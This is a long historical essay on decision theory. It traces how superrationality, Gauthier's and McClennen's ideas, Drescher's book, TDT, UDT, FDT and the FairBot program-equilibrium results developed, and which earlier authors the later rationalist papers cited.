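In a 2009 blog review, also titled *Good and Real*, Peter McCluskey agreed with Drescher's conclusions but found the reasoning unconvincing. He described the subjunctive relation as something between causation and correlation, and couldn't see why it should count for more than a correlation unless it was causation. He was willing to say that one-boxing *causes* the money to be in the box. He wanted a better concept of choice that separates when a person makes a choice from when she notices that it is irrevocable.

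If the agent has in effect chosen before the predictor takes its snapshot, her choice can cause the prediction in the ordinary way. This explanation is simpler than Drescher's account of Newcomb's problem but harder to apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player's choice, however early she makes it, has no effect on a stranger in another room. McCluskey thought that superrationality also involved some counterintuitive kind of causality, but he does not explain in his short review how it would work.

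Wei Dai quoted McCluskey's complaint on LessWrong and said that he couldn't make sense of the subjunctive relation either. He also thought that Drescher's chapter on ethics overlooked an important difference between Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ, because a player in the dilemma can gain by looking for a way to defect while the other cooperates. He suggested counting the decision to look for one as a defection, or as a probable one. He regarded the subjunctive relation as partial progress towards a solution rather than a well-defined idea, and suspected that Drescher would agree. Drescher's 2009 talk supports this suspicion, since he said there that a fully convincing case would need a theory he had not presented.

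Yudkowsky's main disagreement with Drescher was about ethics. After long conversations with him, Yudkowsky thought Drescher was trying to get far too much "ought" out of decision theory, to the point of believing that TDT yields morality itself. The objection is serious because the argument covers how agents should pursue the goals they have, not which goals to have, so two cruel agents could use it to cooperate in cruelty.

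Academic philosophers mostly ignored the book. Dai found few reviews and almost no citations in Google Scholar, and it worried him that defenders of EDT and CDT had felt no need to answer Drescher. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't concern him at all. Dai also reported that Drescher had come to consider the book's approach to decision theory inadequate and was starting over. Drescher seemed to think UDT was more promising, though possibly not right either.

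## What the first rationalist writings credited, 2008 to 2010

Drescher said in 2009 that his argument still needed a theory. Yudkowsky had already been working on one. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a blog post from January 2008, he wrote that he had set out to develop a theory that recommends taking one box, but that he wrote long papers too slowly to publish it. People on LessWrong went on to discuss this theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), without a full account of it. Dai posted the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in August 2009, partly because he saw little hope that TDT would appear soon. Yudkowsky presented his theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

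An author who argues from an earlier work has plainly used it, but one who mentions it after developing his own theory may have found it only afterwards. Two authors can also reach much the same idea independently, so a resemblance alone doesn't show that one influenced the other.

### "Rational agents should WIN"

In the 2008 post, a superintelligence called Omega takes the place of Newcomb's predictor and has been right in all 100 games so far. Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting a new theory was his principle that "Rational agents should WIN". He agreed that one-boxing is easy to argue for in words, and that the hard part is finding coherent mathematics that recommends it without giving absurd answers to other problems.

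Lewis had said that the predictor reserves its riches for the irrational. Yudkowsky disagreed, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. A reasoner who wants the million can therefore use any method that leads to one-boxing. Yudkowsky could imagine a different being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or for always picking the option that comes last in the alphabet.

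In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky turned this into a condition on the problems a theory should solve. A problem is *decision-determined* if the agent's payoff depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches that decision. He argued that an EDT or CDT agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. No theory could win on every problem, since a being could fine anyone who follows that theory.

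McClennen had also judged methods of choice by how well they served the chooser's own goals, so Velleman's objection to McClennen applies to Yudkowsky too. A two-boxer can say that Yudkowsky chose his theory by the wrong standard.

### An opponent who wants paperclips

Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, from September 2008, tried to make readers feel tempted to defect. He thought people couldn't really imagine being selfish prisoners, even when told to. So he replaced one prisoner with humanity and the other with a *paperclip maximizer*, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease. The substance that cures it can also be made into paperclips, and the two sides can produce that substance only by working together.

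| | Paperclip maximizer cooperates | Paperclip maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Few people would give up a billion lives to be fair to a machine that wants two paperclips. Binmore insisted that the payoffs must already include any sympathy for the other player, and here there is none. Yudkowsky added in a postscript that he still thought two rational agents could sometimes cooperate in such a game, but he wanted readers to stop seeing mutual cooperation as good in itself before they considered why those agents might cooperate.

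The example is a harder test for the argument from symmetry than Hofstadter's letter to his friends. Humans and the paperclip maximizer have matching positions in the table but nothing else obviously in common, and the argument works only if they still reason alike about the game.

Some readers already knew the argument. One commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* wrote "Superrationality be damned", because humanity's choice has no causal influence on the machine's. Another recommended Drescher's book for its defence of cooperation in the one-shot game. A later reader put both Hofstadter and Drescher on a reading list, partly to find out which ideas Yudkowsky had got from whom. These comments are evidence of what his readers had read or meant to read, but Yudkowsky can't have got the idea of a one-boxing theory from them, since he had already described his project in January.

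### A node for the result of a computation

TDT starts from the causal diagrams that Judea Pearl developed, in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram should satisfy the *Markov condition*, which means that once you know a variable's direct causes, you can learn nothing more about it except from its effects.

Yudkowsky used two calculators to show how this can fail. Suppose both are about to divide 507 by 13, the problem from Hofstadter's column. You know how each one works and what somebody typed into it, but you haven't worked out the answer. If you then see 39 on one display, you learn what the other will show. Neither calculator influences the other, and you already knew all the physical causes they share, so the ordinary diagram can't account for the connection.

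TDT adds a node for the output of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each display. The condition then holds again, because if you know that the answer is 39, you learn nothing more about one display by looking at the other. The diagram still represents each calculator's possible faults separately.

The theory treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation too. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from this output to the agent's act and another to the predictor's simulation, which determines what goes into the box. CDT evaluates an act by setting the act's own node and leaving the prediction as it was. TDT sets the node for the computation, so the act and the prediction change together. In symbols, the agent picks the option *a* that maximizes the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of

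U(*o*) × P(*o*, if this computation returned *a*).

In Newcomb's problem this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, so the agent takes one box. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, both moves come from the same node, so the agent excludes the outcomes in which only one player defects, with their payoffs of 5 and 0. It compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection.

TDT disagrees with EDT about correlations that don't run through the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum, which protects against them:

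| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. About 81% of chewers then die of abscesses, compared with 20% of non-chewers, so an EDT agent who knew only these overall figures would avoid gum. But people get their genes before they decide whether to chew, and the gene doesn't simulate that decision. Setting the computation's node therefore leaves the probability of having the gene unchanged. Since chewing lowers the risk of death with or without the gene, a TDT agent would chew.

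This makes precise the distinction Drescher had drawn with examples, between links that depend on how the agent chooses and links that don't. It also fills the gap in Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic by giving a TDT agent a reason to ask which shared answer it would prefer.

Whoever draws the diagram, though, must first decide which other processes run the agent's computation, because that determines where the arrows go. This is easy for an exact copy or a full simulation, but for a stranger or a paperclip maximizer it depends on how alike two reasoners must be, a question Hofstadter left open.

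### The debts in the 2010 paper

In the longer of the paper's two abstracts, Yudkowsky says that TDT "formalizes Hofstadter's 'superrationality'". He had known the idea for years, and in an earlier mailing-list exchange he told Dai that he expected superrationality to be much more common among technologically enhanced people than it was then. Dai replied that, as far as he knew, game theorists didn't generally accept it. Yudkowsky answered that Dai had himself described its underlying structure, in a formula that weights each possible state of the multiverse by how probable it would be if the agent chose a given course.

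Others in the same circles also argued about the idea in *Superrationality*, a May 2006 thread on the Extropy mailing list. One contributor thought it supplied something missing from standard game theory. Another restated Hofstadter's argument from memory, then explained why it wasn't convincing.

Hofstadter's influence on TDT is therefore the best documented, but a reader who followed the paper's references would not find his argument. The reference list includes only one of his books, *The Mind's I*, a collection about minds and selves that he edited with Daniel Dennett. It omits the 1983 columns and *Metamagical Themas*. In the same abstract, Yudkowsky promises to review the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't appear in any of the paper's thirteen section titles.

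The sixth section is called "Renormalization", a word that Hofstadter had borrowed from physics to describe superrational players. In physics, the description of a renormalized particle already includes its interactions with other particles. A superrational player's calculations likewise include the fact that the other players are superrational. Yudkowsky doesn't mention Hofstadter in this section, and it is unclear from the paper whether he remembered the word from Hofstadter's column or took it directly from physics.

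McClennen gets much more space, with Yudkowsky spending several pages on McClennen's 1985 essay, which contains the game in which Column gains if Row trusts her to keep to a plan. The discussion comes in a section on precommitment, before Yudkowsky turns to *reflective consistency*, the property of not wanting to replace one's own way of making decisions. Column lacks this property if she pays for a device to control her later choice, because she wants to choose differently from how she otherwise would. Yudkowsky clearly used McClennen to explain what was wrong with the existing theories. But he already had a theory by early 2008, so the discussion doesn't prove that McClennen helped him devise it.

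A footnote lists Drescher among those who had already proposed an alternative to CDT and EDT. This shows only that Yudkowsky knew of *Good and Real* by 2010. He could have learned from the book, which came out in 2006, and he and Drescher later talked at length.

Yudkowsky also uses Parfit's hitchhiker, in a section on whether a reward can fairly depend on what someone would decide. He writes there that people are "not perfectly transparent", but not "perfectly opaque" either. Gauthier made the same point in 1986, when he called people translucent.

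### Who is missing from the references

The reference list contains nothing by Gauthier. It also contains nothing by Danielson, J. V. Howard, McAfee or Tennenholtz, who had all worked on programs that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard's paper was especially relevant because it connected such programs with both the argument from symmetry and Newcomb's problem.

Gauthier's absence is the most surprising, because his work was so close to what Yudkowsky was reading. McClennen's essay appeared in a 1985 collection on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, alongside essays by Gauthier and Lawrence Davis, and Parfit discusses Gauthier's theory at length elsewhere. Yudkowsky may have seen the collection, or he may have read McClennen's essay on its own. The remark about transparency resembles Gauthier's work and could come from it indirectly, but anyone might notice the same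 thing about faces, and this evidence doesn't establish a link.

A work's absence from a reference list is weak evidence that the author hadn't read it. Yudkowsky's list omits Hofstadter's columns, although he certainly knew their argument. For the other omitted works, however, no remark elsewhere in the paper makes up for the missing reference.

### Dai's first version of UDT

Dai introduced his theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) as an attempt to combine "ideas discussed in this forum" with a few of his own. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y.

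S chooses an output as follows:

1. It considers the programs that might describe the universe, including any that run S or something logically related to S.
2. For each possible output, it estimates how all these programs would run if S returned that output on input X.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it started with.

S's choice also determines the behaviour of any program that always gives the same answer as S, even if the two have different texts. The extra space that defeats Howard's MIRRORs would therefore not matter in itself. But Rice's theorem rules out a general test for such agreement, so Dai gave S a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate such connections. He said that nobody knew how to build one, and that translating an AI's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs was another open problem.

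S never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it has observed, but Dai showed that in ordinary cases it will still act as if it had. In one example, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and S must state the probability that the next ball is red, given the draws so far. After one red ball, the right answer is 4/9. S gives this answer because its response to the input "one red ball drawn" affects only the runs that begin with a red ball, so it can ignore the other runs without ruling them out.

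In *counterfactual mugging*, a different problem that people on LessWrong were already discussing, Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that would pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse ends up with $100 either way.

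An agent that updates on seeing heads will keep its money, since it can no longer receive the tails payment. But S's output on the input "heads" also affects Omega's prediction in the tails run, so S takes that run into account and pays. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, paying is worth 50 + 5,000q on average and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000q, so S pays as long as q is above 0.505.

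Under the first version of UDT, an agent chose an output only for the input it had received. This can fail when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose Omega copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. A copy that considers only what to do on seeing "1" has no reason to prefer either option. In February 2010, Dai changed the theory so that the agent first selects the best policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs such as "A on 1, B on 2", and then follows it.

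Dai named no earlier philosopher or game theorist in the 2009 post. He mentioned the forum, the unpublished TDT, one of Yudkowsky's posts about probability, and the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists physically. The editor of an online reprint of Hofstadter's essays writes that superrationality partly inspired both TDT and UDT. Yudkowsky's abstract supports this for TDT. The evidence for UDT is more indirect, because Dai knew of superrationality from the mailing list and drew on discussions of TDT but didn't mention Hofstadter in the post.

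Two other precedents, Drescher's case of the visibly empty box and McClennen's note on what an agent *would* have resolved earlier, are closer to UDT's main idea. Dai mentions neither in his post, and nothing in it suggests that he was drawing on them.

It wasn't clear at first that UDT would cooperate. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one commenter imagined two people who each design an AI to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with the programs hidden from each other. The commenter did not think it irrational for people to defect there, and so reasoned that the designers would want their AIs to defect too, even if that meant adding an exception to the theory. To avoid exceptions, the commenter suggested that an AI might do whatever its creator would have wanted for each possible input. Another participant called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

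## Works recognized late, 2010 to the present

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper discussed McClennen over several pages but cited neither Gauthier nor anyone who had written programs that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. By 2014 at the latest, rationalist papers had cited the work on such programs, and by 2017 they had cited Gauthier.

### FairBot and its predecessors

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, a group that included Yudkowsky looked for programs that could cooperate without having identical source code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published the results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They complained that programs like Howard's MIRROR would end up in "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

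Their simplest alternative is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. When two FairBots meet, each must prove that the other will cooperate, so it might seem that they could just as well both defect. Holly Smith had raised the same difficulty about Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

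A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Suppose the axioms prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, *then* it is true. Löb showed that the axioms must then prove the statement itself. The argument for FairBot goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will. The axioms therefore prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
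3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The result depends on which move requires a proof. By the same reasoning, two programs will both defect if each is written to defect when it can prove that the other will defect, and to cooperate otherwise.

Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. It also works for two FairBots whose source code differs, even if they are written in different programming languages. A FairBot that searches only for proofs up to some maximum length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

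FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate whatever anyone else does, so it gets 3 where it could get 5. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this loss by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. It needs an extra axiom for the second proof, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For example, FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no proof exists that the defector will cooperate, but PrudentBot can't show that no such proof exists using Peano arithmetic alone.

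PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues show that it could not do all this by checking only how its opponent plays against it. Once a program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, so that check cannot distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator.

These two programs closely resemble Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators from 1992. Gauthier had called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster, and the 2014 paper contains an answer to that kind of complaint. In its example, you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an unconditional cooperator,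 yet nobody thinks you should cooperate in return by going out and spreading the virus. The example works because a virus has no interests that most people care about, but Gauthier was worried about exploiting trusting people, so it doesn't really answer him.

The authors found no program that was best in any satisfactory sense, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. They also did not think they had shown that intelligent agents would cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, since real agents don't reliably exchange source code and the proofs may take impossibly long to find.

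### A well-researched list with a gap in it

The 2014 paper describes its predecessors much better than one might expect from a group working mostly outside universities. It opens with Rapoport's argument from symmetry, quoted in J. V. Howard's words, and cites Hofstadter's 1985 book for the name "superrationality". It describes as controversial the claim that knowing the other player has similar abilities is enough to justify cooperation. It takes the idea of players who exchange code numbers from Binmore, noting in a footnote that he considers cooperation irrational.

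The rationalists credit Howard and McAfee with the program that recognizes its own text, and write that Tennenholtz "reproduced this result". They give a fuller history of the result than Tennenholtz did. They also cite the later folk theorems, van der Hoek and colleagues' work on model checking, and Canning's paper on players as machines. They name Drescher among the project's philosophical inspirations and thank him for comments.

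Danielson is missing, although his programs are closer to FairBot and PrudentBot than MIRROR is. Gauthier, whose theory Danielson was trying to implement, and McClennen are also missing. Tennenholtz names Danielson in his paper, so someone who started there could have found him.

Later papers on program games kept most of the history that Barasz and colleagues assembled. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which extends their approach to agents with limited resources, credits Tennenholtz with defining program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz, as well as Hofstadter, but for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which he wrote before his columns on superrationality.

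Other research now also borrows from AI-safety decision theory. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot as its worked example of a program equilibrium. A player gains nothing by submitting a program that defects against FairBot, because FairBot will find no proof of cooperation and will defect too.

### Gauthier gets a mention

The philosophers waited longer for recognition. MIRI's March 2017 blog announcement, *New paper*, presented functional decision theory (FDT) as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, taking into account everything else in the world that depends on that function.

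*Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), by Nate Soares of MIRI and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein, calls FDT a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT. The paper adds that Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Gauthier "and others" had proposed related ideas. For Gauthier it cites *Assure and Threaten*, the 1994 article in which he moved from dispositions to deliberation. This was a sensible choice, because by then he no longer relied on a mechanism that forces people to keep their word.

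Spohn and Meacham can't have been sources for the original theories, which Yudkowsky and Dai had developed by 2009. Meacham's article on binding oneself came out in 2010, and Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should one-box came out in 2012. The four seem to have reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Only Gauthier's article is old enough to count as a neglected predecessor.

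Later in 2017, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gave a slightly longer list of people who had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT": Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier, Drescher, Dai and Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky and Soares also credit Drescher with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. But they don't mention his *subjunctive means-end relation* when they introduce *subjunctive dependence*, their name for the link between an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it. They may have taken the word "subjunctive" from him, though philosophers have long used it for statements about what would happen if something else did.

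McClennen appears in both 2017 papers only as an editor of the volume in which Gibbard and Harper published their account of CDT. Hofstadter doesn't appear in either.

| | Barasz and colleagues | Soares and Levinstein | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hofstadter** | Cited for superrationality | Absent | Absent |
| **Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz** | Cited for self-recognizing programs | Absent | Absent |
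| **Gauthier** | Absent | Named for related ideas | Named for similar ideas |
| **McClennen** | Absent | Only as an editor | Only as an editor |
| **Drescher** | Named as an inspiration | Absent | Named for similar ideas and the transparent boxes |
| **Danielson** | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Yudkowsky was an author of both the 2014 paper and *Functional Decision Theory*, but of the twenty works cited in the earlier paper, only Drescher's book and a 1938 paper by the logician Stephen Kleene are also cited in the later one. Each reference list seems to fit the paper's readers. The 2014 authors presented a version of their paper at a computer science workshop and cited people who had studied programs. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for philosophers, so they cited philosophers. The lack of a citation to Hofstadter in one paper is therefore poor evidence that its authors hadn't read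 him.

Terminology may partly explain Hofstadter's absence. Demski and the other contributors to the Alignment Forum entry observe that LessWrong uses Hofstadter's word "superrationality" inconsistently because Yudkowsky preferred the plain word "rational". Someone who thinks superrationality is just rationality has less reason to mention Hofstadter or his term.

### Two examples without their history

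Yudkowsky and Soares end with examples where they could naturally have mentioned the earlier writers. In one, voting costs an agent $1,000, and she receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If the ten know that they all follow CDT, each will vote only if she already expects the other nine to. Ten agents who follow FDT will all vote, because each expects the others to reason as she does. Hofstadter had applied the same reasoning to voting in 1983. The example avoids Binmore's objection that one vote hardly ever matters, since here every vote is necessary.

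In the other example, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, but it takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and she would pay $1,000 to skip any one of them. If she follows CDT, she skips today, because going won't cause her later selves to go. If she follows FDT, she notices that next week's decision is the same as today's, so she should expect to decide it the same way. If getting fit takes forty trips, making them all costs her $40,000 and gains her $1,000,000.

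McClennen wrote about conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves. He thought an agent should go to the gym because she has adopted a plan to go, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think she should go because her later selves will decide the same question in the same way. They promote FDT as needing no precommitment, which was McClennen's main claim for resolute choice, but they don't compare the two theories.

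### How the philosophers received it

Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revision. Schwarz published his report because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory wasn't gaining much traction among philosophers. He also thought the theory was wrong, but treated that as a separate matter.

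*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented functional decision theory (FDT) in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. Its argument builds on a puzzle that Gibbard and Harper had already made familiar. Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if he and Death are in the same city.

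In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the man can pay $1 to toss a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Suppose survival is worth $1,000 to him and fleeing is free. The coin gives him an even chance of living, so paying for the toss is worth $499. But a follower of CDT treats Death's location as fixed. If he thinks Death is in Damascus with probability q, he values staying there at $1,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing at $1,000 × q. One of these is always at least $500, so he turns down the coin and dies. This is a more effective argument against CDT than Newcomb's problem, because few people want to defend the man's choice.

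The anonymized journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* has the same sentence about Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier. It blacks out the names of Dai and Yudkowsky, presumably to hide from referees who wrote the paper. It doesn't mention Gauthier again, but it later describes Spohn as possibly the only causal decision theorist whose version of CDT escapes one of the paper's counterexamples.

By 2024 academic philosophers could mention FDT without introducing it at length. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) lists FDT and Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* as two rivals of EDT that agree with it about Newcomb's problem. However, Levinstein had helped to develop FDT, so this is not quite outside recognition.

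### Oesterheld goes back to the letter

Caspar Oesterheld, who also devised the program that randomly stops simulating, gave Hofstadter his fullest credit. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends and simplifies the payoffs. A player who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a player who defects gets $5. Each player therefore gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

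Oesterheld distinguishes two versions of the letter, which Hofstadter had conflated in his columns. In one, the organizer tells the players that they are all highly rational, and in the other that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. For a follower of EDT, cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, or the probability that each of the nineteen others cooperates by about 13 percentage points. People who reason similarly could be correlated enough for this even if they are not perfectly rational.

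Oesterheld then extended the argument to a universe so large that it probably contains many distant civilizations. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left to reduce where you live. You can do 1 unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art or knowledge. If they face the reverse choice and reason as you do, your helping them is evidence that they will help you. He thought superrationality had few implications for dealings between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide.

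Oesterheld notes that Lawrence Davis discussed the basic argument in 1977 and Terence Horgan in 1981, before Hofstadter named it. His appendix on related work has a section on Drescher's treatment of superrationality.

### Gauthier and McClennen on the forums

The papers that mention Gauthier do so only in passing, but a later forum essay examines his theory closely. Its author agrees that a disposition to cooperate can be worth acquiring, but doubts that this makes it rational to act on it. Suppose an eccentric pays you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you tear out some of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" in the next few hours. You press it and take the money home, where your roommate finishes a puzzle and shouts "Eureka!" It doesn't seem rational to tear out your hair at that point, since you already have the money.

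This case resembles Parfit's man who burns his manuscripts, and it is a weak test of Gauthier's view for the same reason. The eccentric never predicted what you would do afterwards, whereas the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker did. The essay's author suspects that people who want to call paying the driver rational would do better to rely on something like FDT than on Gauthier's argument that acts are rational if they come from useful dispositions.

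The same author also finds a problem that Gauthier shares with defenders of UDT. Gauthier wanted people to keep bargains they would have made but never did. A follower of UDT keeps to a policy that would have looked best before she learned certain things. Both have to say which earlier or imaginary situation counts, and why. A puzzle like Newcomb's comes with starting probabilities, but in real life people already know a great deal when they begin reasoning. Gauthier arguably has the harder task, since he must also justify choosing one particular bargaining situation.

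McClennen's vocabulary came up again in a 2024 exchange, when Dai and other contributors tried to relate updatelessness to the academic terms. Dai and another participant had taken their definitions of sophisticated and resolute choice from the Stanford Encyclopedia. One contributor proposed calling a decision theory dynamically stable if becoming resolute would never change how an agent that follows it acts. Under this definition, CDT is unstable and UDT is supposed to be stable.

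Another participant, who had taken notes on McClennen's 1990 book, found parts of it unclear. Sometimes McClennen seems to mean that an agent can make internal commitments, and sometimes that its choices take account of how it reached its current situation. Gustafsson's six versions of resolute choice suggest that the participant was right to be puzzled. The participant also thought the proposed definition begged the question, because it doesn't explain what is *wrong* with an agent that would gain from commitments. A sophisticated chooser could accept the label "unstable" and still deny having made a mistake.

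### Why it took so long

The rationalists had different aims from the people they overlooked. Gauthier was trying to justify morality, and McClennen was trying to show that one can reject the independence axiom without losing money. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule for artificial agents, which they expected to face Newcomb-like problems often because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. Someone looking for such a rule in 2008 would have had no obvious reason to read Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. The early theories also took shape in forum posts, which didn't require a literature review.

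University researchers also missed each other's work. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each came up with the self-recognizing program independently. Such reinvention was likely because the work was scattered across economics, philosophy and computer science.

But isolation explains less about the later papers. By 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares knew of Gauthier's article and still called FDT "an entirely new decision theory". Their paper, more than thirty pages long, had room to explain the difference, but it gives him one sentence, which doesn't mention that he, too, wanted agents to keep their word without outside enforcement. Yudkowsky had also read McClennen and used his work to criticize the standard theories, but left him out of the paper where the comparison would have mattered most.

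## How far the later theories repeat the earlier ones

A fair comparison of the earlier and later theories has to cover both their verdicts and their reasons, because two theories can both imply that an agent should cooperate, but for quite different reasons.

### The rule

An FDT agent picks the output that would have the best results if its decision function returned it. Yudkowsky and Soares use one formula for CDT, EDT and FDT, in which the agent maximizes the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of

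P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*).

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, and the first term is the probability of *o* in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. The theories differ in how they construct that case. An EDT agent updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it did *a*. A CDT agent changes the act and whatever the act causes. An FDT agent changes the output of its function and everything that subjunctively depends on that output.

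Correlation alone doesn't count as this kind of dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

### Six cases

Four of the test cases are familiar: a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the same game against a different agent, Newcomb's problem, and Parfit's hitchhiker after the driver has taken him home. In the second case, the other agent follows the player's reasoning well and cooperates only if it expects the player to cooperate.

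In Schwarz's blackmail case, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay and tries to threaten only those people, but he has threatened you. Nobody will ever be able to blackmail you again, so refusing can't deter anyone.

The last case is counterfactual mugging, which Dai used to illustrate UDT. In the original version, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks for $100 after tails, and pays $10,000 after heads only to an agent that would have paid after tails. The agent hears about the deal after the toss and will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

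0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply loses $100. Nesov asked whether paying for a benefit in a case that never happened is "an example of winning".

| | Exact copy | Different agent who reads the player | Newcomb's problem | Desert driver | Blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superrationality** | Cooperate | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
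| **Constrained maximization (1986)** | Cooperate | Cooperate | One box, if judged from before the prediction | Pay | Refuse | Pay, if judged from before the toss |
| **Resolute choice** | Cooperate, if planned | Cooperate, if planned | One box if forewarned, otherwise both | Pay, if planned | Probably pay | Keep the money |
| **Drescher** | Cooperate | Cooperate | One box | Pay | Silent | Pay, in a similar case |
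| **TDT** | Cooperate | Cooperate | One box | Pay, unless it updates on being home | Refuse, unless it updates on the threat | Undefined |
| **UDT and FDT** | Cooperate | Cooperate | One box | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

Hofstadter's row is nearly empty because his rule covers only players in the same position. The rule isn't about predictors, but someone could extend it to one-boxing if they accept Lewis's argument that a prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy is a Newcomb problem.

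Gauthier wrote mainly about people bargaining with each other, so two entries in his row rely on a general version of his theory in philosopher Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). In this version, an agent should carry out a plan now if following it maximized expected utility at some earlier time. Gauthier never specified the earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction has been made.

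A resolute chooser must have actually made a plan. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she learns about the prediction only when she sees the boxes, so, as Greene points out, she has no plan to follow and takes both. McClennen also expected a plan to hold only if it left the later self better off. It does for the passenger who has got home, but not for someone who is blackmailed despite planning to refuse, or who has lost Omega's coin toss.

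TDT's formula doesn't specify whether the agent should use its probabilities from before or after an observation, so LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer to Nesov's problem as apparently undefined. FDT shares a row with UDT because Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects whole policies, although their paper mostly evaluates single acts.

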